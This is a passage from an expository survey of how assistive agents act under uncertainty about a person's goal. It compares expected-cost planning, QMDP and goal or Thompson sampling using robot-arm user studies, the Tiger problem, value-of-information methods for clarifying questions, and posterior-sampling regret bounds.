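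Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that sampling better reproduces the graded pattern in the human judgements, but say it is less safe and less helpful. When goals were inferred from actions alone, sampling correlated more closely with the participants' judgements than the expected-cost rule did (0.58 against 0.45), but it was no more helpful to the simulated person.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

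Experiments with simulated people can't measure how annoying an assistant is to use. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) tested the expected-cost rule with real people who steered a robot arm. It compared the rule with *blending*, which predicts the most likely goal and mixes the user's command with the robot's own movement towards that goal. The more confident the system is in its prediction, the more the robot contributes. In this study, confidence was zero when the robot's hand was far from every object and rose steadily as the hand approached one.

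Blending, like the most-likely-goal rule, follows one goal at a time, but it does little until confidence in that goal is high. Neither this study nor its successor includes goal sampling in its comparisons.

The researchers made two changes to the usual expected-cost calculation. When estimating the cost-to-go, they assumed the user would stop steering and let the robot finish the job. This made the Q-values easy to compute and less dependent on an accurate model of the user. They also added a penalty for deviating from the user's command, because earlier studies suggested people like to stay in control.

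Ten people with robotics experience each picked up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each system, and half of them started with blending. They finished faster with the expected-cost system (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

Even so, they seemed to prefer blending. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the expected-cost system), the average answer was 2.9. With so few people, the preference wasn't statistically significant, but they reported feeling significantly more in control with blending. One participant said of the expected-cost system, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own". People who liked that system tended to let it do most of the task and corrected it only when necessary, while those who preferred blending often steered against it.

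Javdani and colleagues ran a larger study in 2017 with the feeding robot. Twenty-two people completed it, each trying to spear a chosen piece of food five times with each of four systems. The systems were the expected-cost system, blending, direct control with no help from the robot, and full autonomy, in which the robot picked a piece of food itself. The joystick controlled only two kinds of movement at a time, so without help people had to keep switching between three modes to move and turn the fork.

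The expected-cost system took 18.5 seconds on average, less time than blending needed to reach the confidence level at which it starts helping. People succeeded more often with the expected-cost system than with blending, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.0498). Eight people never had to switch modes with the expected-cost system. Blending was not significantly better than direct control on success rate, time or mode switches. This time, people significantly preferred the expected-cost system to blending.

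Javdani and colleagues think the order of the steps explains why people's preferences changed. In the grasping task, people could bring the hand close to an object themselves, and blending then helped them turn the hand. In the feeding task, they had to start with the tedious part, turning the fork, and blending couldn't help yet because its confidence was still too low.

This doesn't show how sampling would have done. The fork has to turn to the same angle for every piece of food, so an assistant that sampled a goal at the start would also have turned it immediately. The experiment therefore shows that helping early is better than waiting for a confident prediction, and either rule would allow early help. The two rules would differ mainly in the sideways movement between the pieces of food. If a sampling assistant redrew its goal at each of the robot's 50 updates a second, the arm could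 hardly follow each draw, and its movement would be close to the average of the goal policies' movements.

Full autonomy was the fastest of the four systems, but people tended to rank it below direct control. It acted without regard to which piece they wanted, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". With the expected-cost system, if the camera gave the wrong position for a piece of food, the robot kept pulling the fork back to that position while the user tried to correct it.

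### Wrapping gifts with a robot

In the third study, a person and a robot worked side by side on a row of four boxes. The person tied a ribbon around each box and the robot stamped the top. They weren't supposed to work on the same box at once, so the robot had to predict which box the person would go to next and choose another.

Javdani and colleagues compared three ways for a robot to choose which box to stamp while working with a person. The expected-cost robot favoured boxes the person was unlikely to want and kept adjusting as the person moved. The predict-then-act robot waited until it was at least 50% sure of the person's next box, then committed to a different one. The third robot stamped the boxes in a fixed random order and ignored the person. Twenty-six people worked with all three, but because of tracking errors the distance measurements covered only 21 of them.

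The expected-cost robot never came within 8 centimetres of the person's hand, the distance the researchers counted as a collision. The predict-then-act robot was that close 0.44% of the time, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers attribute this to the robot not monitoring the person after it chose a box. A predict-then-act robot that kept updating its beliefs might have avoided these collisions without averaging over goals.

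The expected-cost robot was also slower, with wrapping and stamping all the boxes taking 65.9 seconds on average, compared with 60.6 for the predict-then-act robot and 58.6 for the fixed-order robot. This was partly because the other two robots could use a better motion planner, which required a settled destination. People spent less time waiting for the expected-cost robot than for the fixed-order robot (0.46 seconds against 1.62), but the expected-cost robot's own slowness far outweighed this saving.

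On a seven-point scale for safety and teamwork, people gave the expected-cost robot an average of 5.3, the predict-then-act robot 5.2 and the fixed-order robot 5.1. Collisions significantly lowered the ratings. They happened in 12 of the 26 trials with the fixed-order robot, 8 with the predict-then-act robot and none with the expected-cost robot. In trials without a collision, people rated the expected-cost robot no higher than the others.

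## Finding out what the goal is

The people in these experiments revealed their goals by steering or reaching. An assistant can often find out sooner by asking a question or pausing to watch. These actions take time and may bring no goal any closer, so their main benefit is the information they provide. Neither QMDP nor goal sampling accounts for this benefit. QMDP assumes that the goal is about to become clear whatever the assistant does, and goal sampling acts as if it were already clear. QMDP can therefore put off a decision forever, and goal sampling won't delay one even when it should.

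### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the value of information with a small puzzle that researchers still use to test POMDP methods. An agent stands in front of two doors. One has a tiger behind it and the other has a prize, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent earns 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the game continues. The agent tries to maximise its total points, with a discount factor of 0.95 that makes a point count 5% less for each step of delay and keeps the total finite.

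The tiger's location plays the part of the hidden goal. An agent that always knew it would earn 10 points at every step, for a total of 10 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 200. QMDP assumes that it will be in this position from the next step onwards, so it adds 0.95 × 200 = 190 to the immediate reward of every action. If q is the probability that a door is safe, the Q-values are

listening: −1 + 190 = 189

opening the door: 10q − 100(1 − q) + 190 = 90 + 110q.

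Opening the door is better than listening only when q is above 0.9. At the start q is 0.5, which makes opening either door worth 145, so QMDP listens. One growl raises q to 0.85 for the door on the opposite side, and QMDP listens again. A second growl from the same side raises q to about 0.97 and QMDP opens the door, while a growl from the other side returns q to 0.5. QMDP therefore listens until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. Kaelbling and colleagues found this policy to be optimal. Its true value is about 19.4, roughly a tenth of QMDP's estimate, but QMDP still ranks the actions correctly.

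Goal sampling does very badly, with an expected total of −900 points. It draws a location for the tiger and opens the other door. The tiger is behind that door half the time, so each opening loses 45 points on average. The tiger then moves, so the outcome gives the agent no information about the tiger's next location.

QMDP succeeds here partly by luck. The 190 points for the future are the same for every action and cancel out, so QMDP only compares the penalty for listening with the immediate reward for opening a door. *Convex Is Back* (Koutas, Hettegger and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold of 0.9 for an agent with only one move left, which has no use for information. The threshold doesn't depend on how accurately the agent hears or on the discount.

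The optimal policy depends on how accurately the agent hears. When the agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues find that it should wait until it has heard the tiger on one side five more times than on the other. QMDP opens a door at a lead of four, when the chance of meeting the tiger is 7.8%, compared with 4.3% at a lead of five. With a discount factor of 0.95, waiting for a lead of five improves the expected total reward from −16.6 to −13.8.

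If the agent's hearing is no better than chance, QMDP listens for ever. Koutas and colleagues point out that this is the best it can do, because losing 1 point per step is better than losing 45. So listening is useful in this game partly because it lets the agent avoid opening a door while losing few points per step.

If the agent can also *wait*, an action that has zero reward and reveals nothing, QMDP assigns waiting a value of 190, one point more than listening. At q = 0.5 the agent therefore waits for ever, as in the example with W, and earns 0, although listening could have earned it 19.4.

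Looking one step further ahead fixed that example but isn't enough here. A single growl raises q only to 0.85, and at that value QMDP still waits rather than opening a door. A planner that looks one step ahead therefore doesn't listen, because it would lose a point for information it wouldn't use. With two steps of lookahead, the planner starts to listen, because two matching growls would lead it to open a door.

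### Does QMDP ever listen?

Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, claim that an agent using QMDP or hindsight optimisation would never listen in the Tiger problem. In their simpler version of the problem, the agent hears perfectly and opens only one door. Opening the safe door earns 100 points, opening the tiger's door earns 0, and listening loses 1.

The paper's equation contradicts the claim. Under this equation, the agent averages each action's Q-value over the tiger's possible locations and takes the action with the highest average. Listening scores 99, because the agent loses 1 point and then earns 100. Opening either door scores 50, so the agent listens.

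The mistake seems to come from the figure of 100 that Arora and colleagues give as the hindsight value of opening a door. This figure is the fully observed estimate, at the top of Hauskrecht's ordering. It is calculated by choosing the best door separately for each location of the tiger, so it is higher than the value of any single door.

Their argument assumes that these methods only take actions that would be optimal if the agent knew the hidden state. This is true of goal sampling, voting and the most-likely-goal rule, but not of QMDP, which took the middle route in the example with L, R and M even though that route is best for neither goal. Arora and colleagues also prove that any method limited in this way is suboptimal when information is worth more than it costs. The theorem therefore applies to goal sampling but not to QMDP. In their version of the Tiger problem, a goal-sampling agent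 gives up 49 points by not listening.

Their second example is a better argument against QMDP. A drone has to find a car on a grid of nine cells. Climbing costs 2 and reveals where the car is. Flying to a neighbouring cell costs 1, or earns 100 if the car is there. QMDP assumes that the car's location will be known after either action, so it chooses to fly to a neighbouring cell, which costs less and might find the car. The drone then has to search blindly with a limited budget. So Arora and colleagues are right to advise caution about QMDP when gathering information has a cost, though the Tiger problem doesn't show why.

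### When waiting reveals nothing

In the Guessing problem, which Krale and colleagues use as a running example, waiting is a mistake from the start. An agent is in one of two states with equal probability and has to guess which. A correct guess earns a reward of 1, a wrong guess earns 0, and either ends the game. The agent can also wait with no immediate penalty, but waiting gives it no information, and the state has a 20% chance of switching each time. The discount factor γ is at least 0.9.

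The agent can never learn anything, so it should guess immediately, for an expected reward of 0.5. QMDP assigns a value of 0.5 to guessing but γ to waiting, because it assumes the agent will know the state at the next step and then guess correctly. The agent therefore waits forever and earns 0. Goal sampling draws one of the states and guesses it, which earns the optimal 0.5. It succeeds only because it never waits, since it follows the policy of an agent that knows the state and has no reason to wait.

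Tighter bounds don't solve the problem. Under the fast informed bound, the agent learns only its previous state, which is still correct 80% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.8γ. Krale and colleagues' two-step version lowers the estimate for waiting twice to 0.68γ². With γ = 0.9, these come to 0.72 and 0.55, both above 0.5, so an agent choosing actions by either bound would still wait. A designer would do better to limit how many times the agent can wait before committing.

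### An action that reveals everything

Goal sampling can also miss information that is very easy to get. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) describe a machine with k numbered levers. Exactly one lever gives 1 point, the rest give nothing, and each is equally likely to be the winner. There is also a lever 0, which gives 1/(2θ) points, where θ is the number of the winning lever. Anyone who pulls lever 0 can therefore work out which lever wins.

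Lever 0 never yields more than half a point, so it is never the best lever, and Thompson sampling never pulls it. It tries the other levers one at a time and, with 20 levers, wastes 9.5 pulls on average before it finds the winner. An agent that starts with lever 0 gives up about 0.91 points on the first pull and wins every time after that.

The expected-cost rule does pull lever 0 in this case, but only because lever 0 pays more on average, about 0.09 compared with 0.05 for each of the others. In general, its average payment is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) ÷ 2k, which is more than 1/k once there are at least four numbered levers. If lever 0 paid a hundredth as much, it would identify the winning lever just as clearly, but the rule would try the other levers one by one instead.

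### People who show what they want

An assistant has an advantage over the agent in the Tiger problem, because the actions of the person it is helping reveal something about the goal. If those actions would reveal the same amount whatever the assistant did, the assistant has no reason to act just to gather information, and it doesn't matter that QMDP places no value on doing so. In that case, QMDP's only remaining error is the assumption that the goal will become clear sooner than it does.

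In the special class of problems that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify, a single move by the person can be enough to show which goal they have. In their block-building example, the person and the robot each have one block left to place, and the person moves first. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

A literal-minded robot, which doesn't treat the person's moves as signals, may start more than two-thirds sure that the person wants the second shape when they want the first. If the person places a block at the side, the robot still favours the second shape, as in the earlier calculation, and completes it by putting a block on top. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the second shape and completes it by putting a block at the side, so the person has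 no way to get the first shape.

The robot's choice of action doesn't cause this, since it takes the best action given its beliefs. A goal-sampling robot would sometimes avoid the problem. If it gave the first shape a probability of 0.2 at the start, that probability would rise to one-third after the person placed a block at the side, so the robot would build the first shape a third of the time. But if the person wanted the second shape and made the same move, the robot would also ruin that shape a third of the time.

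Lazarski and Fernández Fisac change how the robot interprets the person by having it assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wants the second shape can start on top or at the side, but starting on top removes all doubt about the goal, so a slightly unreliable robot is more likely to respond correctly. A person who thinks this through will start on top for the second shape and at the side for the first. A robot that expects this can tell which shape they want from a single move, whatever it believed before.

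This works under two conditions. Each goal must have a move that is best for it and for no other goal, once the person takes the robot's interpretation into account. Making that move must also let the pair do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such problems *action-separable* and prove that one round of this reasoning gives the pair an optimal strategy for the whole task. Because one move reveals the goal, the QMDP assumption is true and the robot needs no belief-space planning. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions available to each side.

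The proof assumes a perfectly rational person who chooses moves to inform the robot, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only on the two-shape example, without real people. If the person doesn't think about the robot, the method can do worse than literal interpretation. Suppose 80% of people want the second shape, and half of those start at the side because it makes no difference to them. The new robot interprets this as a request for the first shape, so it builds the wrong thing 40% of the time. The literal robot always builds the second shape and is wrong only 20% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot at least responds to what the person does, which gives the person a way to control it. This helps someone who learns how the robot interprets their moves more than it helps someone using the robot for the first time.

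### Asking the person

The assistant can also ask what the goal is. In the example with L, R and M, suppose that a question always gets a clear and truthful answer. After the answer, the assistant can finish at a cost of 4 under either goal. Without asking, its best option at p = 0.5 is M, which costs 6. The answer therefore saves 2. This saving is called the *value of information*, and the question is worth asking if it costs less than that.

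The value of a question depends on what the assistant would do without it. If M weren't available, the assistant's expected cost would be 12, and the same question would be worth 8. So an assistant with a good hedge has less reason to ask. It also has less reason to ask when it is fairly sure of the goal. At p = 0.95, the question is worth only 0.8.

An assistant that uses goal sampling never asks what the goal is, because it follows a policy designed for a known goal. With QMDP, the assistant asks at p = 0.5 if the question costs less than 2, which is the correct threshold in this case. But it would also ask an irrelevant question, such as one about the weather, at the same cost, because QMDP treats the goal as known after any action.

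An agent can also choose questions by *information gain*, meaning how much an answer is likely to reduce uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents that use software tools for someone whose goal is only partly known. The agents ask a question when the answer is likely to reduce uncertainty about the goal and improve their use of the tools.

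The second condition is important because choosing questions by information gain alone can lead to useless ones. Suppose there are 16 equally likely bowls, eight in a row on the left and eight in a row on the right. Asking for the bowl's position in its row gains three bits, while asking which side it is on gains only one. But if the person is going to steer the last few centimetres themselves, the assistant only needs to know the side.

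Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a language model to estimate the value of asking a question. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, predicts how the user would answer under each possibility, and works out how each answer would change those probabilities. The agent then compares the best action it could take now with the actions it would take after each answer. It asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost, and acts once no question is worth asking.

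The more common method is to keep asking questions until the model's confidence passes a threshold, but a single threshold can't suit every task. In one test, Dong and colleagues combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold they tried. Across four kinds of task and several question penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

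Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add the possibility that the user will correct the assistant after it acts. This can make it better not to ask, because every question takes up the user's time, while a correction is needed only when the assistant is wrong. If a question costs c, a correction costs k, and the assistant's best guess is right with probability p, it should act without asking when (1 − p)k is less than c. With p = 0.8 and k = 5, for example, a question has to cost less than 1 to be worth asking. This reasoning applies only to mistakes that the user can correct, so it wouldn't have justified opening the wrong red door in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzle.

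Their assistant, REVOIR, did seem to follow this logic. When simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, it often concluded that asking first had no benefit. In a test of household tasks where users couldn't be fully satisfied unless the assistant learned their preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of them. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. General-purpose reasoning models did not adapt in the same way, and they asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer.

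These results come from users simulated by language models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the test harder by giving the assistant a model of the user that differed from the one generating the answers. Real people may still be vaguer or less patient than either model.

### Planning more than one question ahead

Both of these methods value a question by assuming that the assistant will act straight after the answer. The Tiger problem shows how this can go wrong. In one version, there is no discounting and the problem ends when the agent opens a door. After one growl, opening the door more likely to be safe is worth −6.5 on average. A second growl will either confirm that choice or make the two doors equally likely to be safe. The agent could open the same door either way, so the second growl is worth nothing by this calculation. The agent therefore stops listening and takes a 15% chance of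 meeting the tiger, for an expected total of −7.5 including the first growl.

QMDP does better here, even though it assigns no value to information. It scores listening at −1 + 10 = 9, so it keeps listening until a door is at least 99.1% likely to be safe. This takes a lead of three growls and earns about 5.2 points on average, more than stopping at any other lead. A person's answer usually removes more uncertainty than a growl does, so the problem should be less serious in conversation, but it can still arise when the assistant would need two answers to change what it does.

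Planners that search many steps ahead can miss the value of information too. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pokharel, 2024) studies POMCP, a widely used planner that tries out sampled futures and concentrates on the actions that have gone well so far. If the agent has to gather information long before it can use it, few of these futures show the benefit of gathering it, and the planner soon neglects that action. Pokharel gives the example of a computer assistant that should ask about the user's goal early, even though the answer won't matter until much later.

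Pokharel's solution adds a term for uncertainty to the formula that decides which actions the planner explores. In tests on a hallway problem, this performed significantly better than ordinary POMCP. But like information gain, a general bonus for reducing uncertainty doesn't distinguish facts that matter to the task from those that don't.

The Minecraft assistant, AssistanceZero, learns to plan with changing beliefs. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that shifts an agent's behaviour towards what has earned more reward. Most of the blocks the PPO assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any and built essentially none of the house. Even after several improvements to the training, it built about 7% of the house, roughly a quarter of AssistanceZero's share.

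AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions. A search uses these predictions to simulate what might follow each action the assistant could take, and what the assistant would then believe. The network also learns to imitate the search's choices. By the end of training, it imitated them well enough that the assistant performed no worse with the search turned off.

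This kind of planning lets the assistant learn from corrections without a separate rule for them. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Real players rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. They also finished the house with significantly fewer actions than when they played alone.

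Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test an expected-cost or goal-sampling assistant in Minecraft, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depends on planning over future beliefs. Good predictions of the goal might explain much of it. Some jobs, such as digging the foundations, require little knowledge of the finished house, and an assistant that minimised expected cost would do those early too. The Minecraft assistant also can't ask questions. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way over whole conversations, with another model playing a user whose task the assistant has to discover. This would give the assistant a reason to ask clarifying questions, because it would be rewarded for completing the task by the end of the conversation.

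## Learning from the results of repeated choices

The case for goal sampling is strongest when an assistant serves the same person many times and can also learn what they want by trying something and seeing how it turns out. Thompson designed his method for repeated decisions in which trying an option is the only way to find out how good it is.

### A safe option and a risky one

Suppose an assistant orders lunch for someone every day. This example uses rewards instead of costs, so the expected-cost rule becomes an *expected-value rule*. The person's usual dish is worth 0.6 to them. A new dish is worth 1 if they like that style of food (goal A) and 0 if they don't (goal B). The two goals are equally likely, and trying the new dish once reveals which is correct.

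The new dish is worth 0.5 on average, so an assistant following the expected-value rule orders the usual one. It learns nothing from that lunch about whether the person would like the new dish, so it orders the usual dish every day after that. An assistant that knew the goal would get 1 under A and 0.6 under B, an average of 0.8. Following the expected-value rule therefore loses an average of 0.2 a day.

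Half the time, the sampling assistant draws A and orders the new dish. If the goal is A, it orders the usual dish once on average before it tries the new one, for an expected loss of 0.4. If the goal is B, it tries the new dish once, for a loss of 0.6. Its total expected loss is therefore at most 0.5, however many lunches there are.

| Expected total reward | After 1 day | After 2 days | After 10 days |
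| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected-value rule | 0.60 | 1.20 | 6.00 |
| Goal-sampling rule | 0.55 | 1.225 | 7.50 |
| New dish on the first day, then the better one | 0.50 | 1.30 | 7.70 |

Sampling is behind after one day and ahead after two. The last row shows the policy belief-space planning would produce if at least two lunches were expected. Sampling does worse than this policy because the date of the experiment is left to chance, but much better than never experimenting.

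### Why the expected-value rule gets stuck

QMDP assumes that the assistant will know the goal from tomorrow onwards, when each lunch will be worth 0.8 on average. With n days left, it scores the usual dish 0.6 + 0.8(n − 1) and the new one 0.5 + 0.8(n − 1). As in the Tiger problem, the future term is the same for every action, so only today's rewards affect the choice. QMDP therefore reduces here to *greedy* choice, which takes the option with the highest average reward under the posterior.

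Greedy choice can also get stuck on one option after the agent has tried them all. Russo and colleagues' tutorial describes an agent with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000 and the third in 2 of 5. Greedy choice takes the first option and probably always will. Thompson sampling takes the third 18% of the time, because that is the probability that it is the best, and almost never takes the second. An agent that explored by picking options at random would waste half its experiments on the second option.

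Economists and statisticians call this problem incomplete learning. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) describes it for an agent with one option of known value and one of unknown value. If the agent's current posterior alone determines its choice, then once it chooses the known option it learns nothing, so its posterior stays the same and it keeps choosing that option forever. Sampling also uses only the posterior, but it avoids this problem because it makes a new random draw each time and so can still choose the unknown option later.

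Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, showed that when the number of possible reward patterns is finite, greedy choice can get stuck if and only if the true pattern has a *decoy*. A decoy is another possible pattern in which an option that is suboptimal under the true pattern gives the same reward but is the best choice. In the lunch example, goal B is a decoy for goal A. The usual dish is worth 0.6 under both goals and is the best choice under B, so eating it any number of times cannot distinguish them. If the true goal is B, there is no decoy, because tasting the new dish immediately rules out A.

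Slivkins and colleagues proved that when there is a decoy, a greedy agent that starts with one noisy result from each option has some chance, which may be very small, of settling on the wrong option forever. Without a decoy, the agent's average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but the same is true of almost any sensible method. They also found that greedy choice can do well when circumstances vary enough. For example, if the usual dish is sold out one day in ten, the greedy assistant will order the new one after ten days on average.

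### How much sampling can lose

*Regret* is how much more the agent loses in total than an agent that knew the goal from the start. Most of the results below are about *Bayesian regret*, which is regret averaged over the goals, weighted by the prior.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) limits this regret by comparing what each round costs with what the agent learns from it. Let r be the expected loss in a round, and i the expected information about which option is best. If r²/i is never more than some number Γ, then over T rounds

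Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ × H × T),

where H is the *entropy* of the best option, or how much information it takes to identify it. The idea is that each round with a large loss must provide a lot of information, and the agent can't gain more than H in total. For Thompson sampling with K options and rewards between 0 and 1, Γ is at most K/2.

In the lunch example, K is 2 and H is about 0.69, so the limit is 8.3 over 100 days and 26 over 1,000 days. Sampling loses less than 0.5 in both cases, so the limit is very loose. The limit is still much lower than the expected-value rule's losses of 20 and 200. The expected-value rule has no such limit because it loses 0.2 a day and gains no information.

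The limit grows with the square root of T. Four times as many rounds double it, so the limit on the average loss per round falls by half. For options that either succeed or fail, the tutorial also cites proofs that Thompson sampling's regret grows as the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is the best possible rate in the long run.

### Tasks with many steps

Most assistance takes several actions, unlike ordering lunch. *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) extends Thompson's idea to Markov decision processes whose rewards and transitions are unknown. The agent draws one complete hypothesis about its environment, works out the best policy under that hypothesis, and follows that policy for a whole attempt at the task, which keeps its exploration consistent.

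Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, called this method PSRL and proved a limit on its regret. With S states, A actions, episodes of τ steps and T steps in total, its Bayesian regret is at most of the order of

τ S √(A T log(SAT)).

The proof assumes that the task comes in episodes of a known length, each of which starts afresh. It also assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the environment follows the same rules throughout. The agent's prior can take any form, provided the true environment is a random draw from it.

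The central step of the proof uses the fact that, at the start of an episode, the true environment and the sampled one have the same probability distribution, given everything the agent knows. The best achievable reward is therefore the same on average in both, so the agent's expected regret equals the expected difference between what its policy would earn in the sampled environment and what it earns in the true one.

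At the first lunch, for example, the assistant's policy would earn 1 in the sampled world if it draws A and 0.6 if it draws B, for an average of 0.8. In the true world, the new dish earns 0.5 on average and the usual one 0.6, for an average of 0.55. The difference, 0.25, equals the regret on the first day. The assistant loses reward only when the policy it follows earns less in the true world than in the sampled one, and following that policy tends to reveal the discrepancy.

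This argument depends on the agent following one policy for the whole episode. If it samples a new environment at every step, its behaviour may not be optimal for any environment it has sampled, so the two averages no longer have to match. It may also move back and forth, as in the corridor, and the episode may end before it reaches the place where its mistake would show.

*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) later reduced the factor S in the limit to its square root, which makes the limit ten times lower with 100 states. However, the proof assumes that learning about one state and action tells the agent nothing about the others. That assumption doesn't suit an unknown goal, because a single goal determines the rewards in every state. For example, an assistant that finds out the person wants the left-hand bowl also learns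 that the right-hand one is worthless.

Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, removed this assumption. They proved that unmodified PSRL achieves the better rate for any prior, including one in which a single hidden goal links all the rewards. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee a better rate than this over many episodes across all priors.

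All of these limits apply to PSRL's regret averaged over the prior, so the regret for an unlikely goal could be much higher. Regret is never negative, so if the average is at most R, the regret for a goal with prior probability b(g) is at most R/b(g). With 20 equally likely goals, the limit for each goal is 20R. Boone, Kone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling*, point out that nobody has proved a worst-case limit for unmodified PSRL that holds without averaging over a prior.

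Boone and colleagues also note that the best policy for a sampled environment can be a poor way to learn about the true one. Their method draws a sample only to decide whether to explore, and uses a separate policy to explore. This partly remedies sampling's neglect of actions that mainly provide information.

### A test with recommendations

The tutorial compares greedy choice with sampling in a simulated recommender that shows each user a ranked list of items. The user reads from the top and clicks the first item that appeals to them, so the system learns nothing about the items below it or those missing from the list. The simulation ran for 20,000 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 different sets of items. This table shows how many fewer clicks each method received than a system given the true appeal of every item.

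| Setting | Sampling | Greedy choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 items, lists of 100, accurate prior | 72 | 135 |
| 50 items, lists of 10, accurate prior | 183 | 334 |
| 1,000 items, lists of 100, uniform prior | 82 | 102 |

Sampling lost a little over half as many clicks as greedy choice when the prior was accurate. Both methods did well, since even the larger loss, 334 clicks, was less than 2% of the number of rounds.

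The uniform prior in the last row gives an untested item an average appeal of 50%, when the true average is about 2%. This overestimate leads greedy choice to keep trying new items, which may be why the gap is smaller. A carefully tuned method that adds a bonus to the estimates of little-tested items lost 160 clicks in the second setting, fewer than sampling, but did worse than sampling in the other two.

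### When trying things isn't worth it

How often sampling picks an option doesn't depend on how much there is to gain from it. Suppose the usual lunch is worth 0.95 instead of 0.6. An assistant that samples still orders the new dish half the time until it has tried that dish, and its expected total loss is still 0.5. But the expected-value rule now loses only 0.025 a day on average, so its total loss takes 20 days to reach 0.5. If the person is leaving after a week, the assistant should stick with the usual dish.

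The right choice depends on how long the arrangement is likely to last. Suppose that after each lunch there is a probability γ that the person will order again. The new dish is then worth trying if the usual one is worth less than 1/(2 − γ). If γ is 0.9, which means ten lunches on average, the threshold is about 0.91. This threshold is the new dish's *Gittins index*. When the options are independent, an agent that always takes the one with the highest index maximises its expected discounted reward. According to the tutorial, calculating these indices takes much more work than sampling, and the result doesn't hold for more complicated problems.

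A discount factor of γ has the same effect as a probability γ of continuing, so an impatient person is like one who may soon leave. At the original value of 0.6, experimenting is worthwhile only if γ is above one-third.

Sampling does even worse when there are many options. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Tse and Van Roy, 2017) considers an unlimited supply of options whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One trial reveals an option's value exactly. Some untried option is always better than those the agent has tried, so Thompson sampling tries a new one every round. It loses 0.5 a round on average, for a total expected loss of 50 when γ = 0.99. Greedy choice loses about 25, because it keeps the first option worth more than 0.5.

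Their solution, *satisficing Thompson sampling*, settles for an option that is good enough:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior, as usual.
2. Find the best option under that hypothesis.
3. Check whether any option the agent has already tried comes within a tolerance ε of that best option, according to the same hypothesis.
4. If so, take the earliest such option. Otherwise, take the best one.

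With ε = 0.1, the agent needs about ten trials to find an option worth at least 0.9. It loses about 5 in total during those trials, and about another 5 over the following hundred or so rounds because it settles for an option slightly below the maximum. The total of about 10 agrees with the limit of 1/√(1 − γ) that Russo, Tse and Van Roy proved, which is 10 when γ = 0.99. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018), Russo and Van Roy extended the analysis to noisy results and showed that no method can do substantially better on that problem.

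The designer still has to choose the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, the lunch assistant would settle for the usual dish at 0.95 after ordering it, which is right for someone staying a week but wrong for someone staying a year.

Experimenting also has no value when the agent will get the same information whatever it chooses. Suppose the person mentions what food they like during the first lunch, whatever they are eating. The expected-value rule then loses 0.2 on the first day and sampling loses 0.25, and neither loses anything afterwards. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that greedy choice fails in bandits because the agent sees only the result of the option it chose, not because it has to choose repeatedly. If the agent could see every option's result, it could pick the one with the best record so far.

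### When helping a person is like this

The feeding robot's situation is very different from the lunch assistant's. The user wants one bite, steers towards it whatever the robot does, and may want a different bite next time. A wrong movement therefore wastes time and teaches the robot little that it wouldn't have learned by watching. The same is largely true of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, where the assistant helps only once.

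A recommender that serves one user for months is much closer to the lunch assistant. Russo, Tse and Van Roy use it as their main example, and stress that the system can't know how long the user will stay, so it must do well early. The user's tastes change slowly, each bad suggestion does little harm, and the user reacts only to what the system shows them. But if the user also searches for things or explains what they dislike, the system gets some of the information without experimenting, and the case for sampling is weaker.

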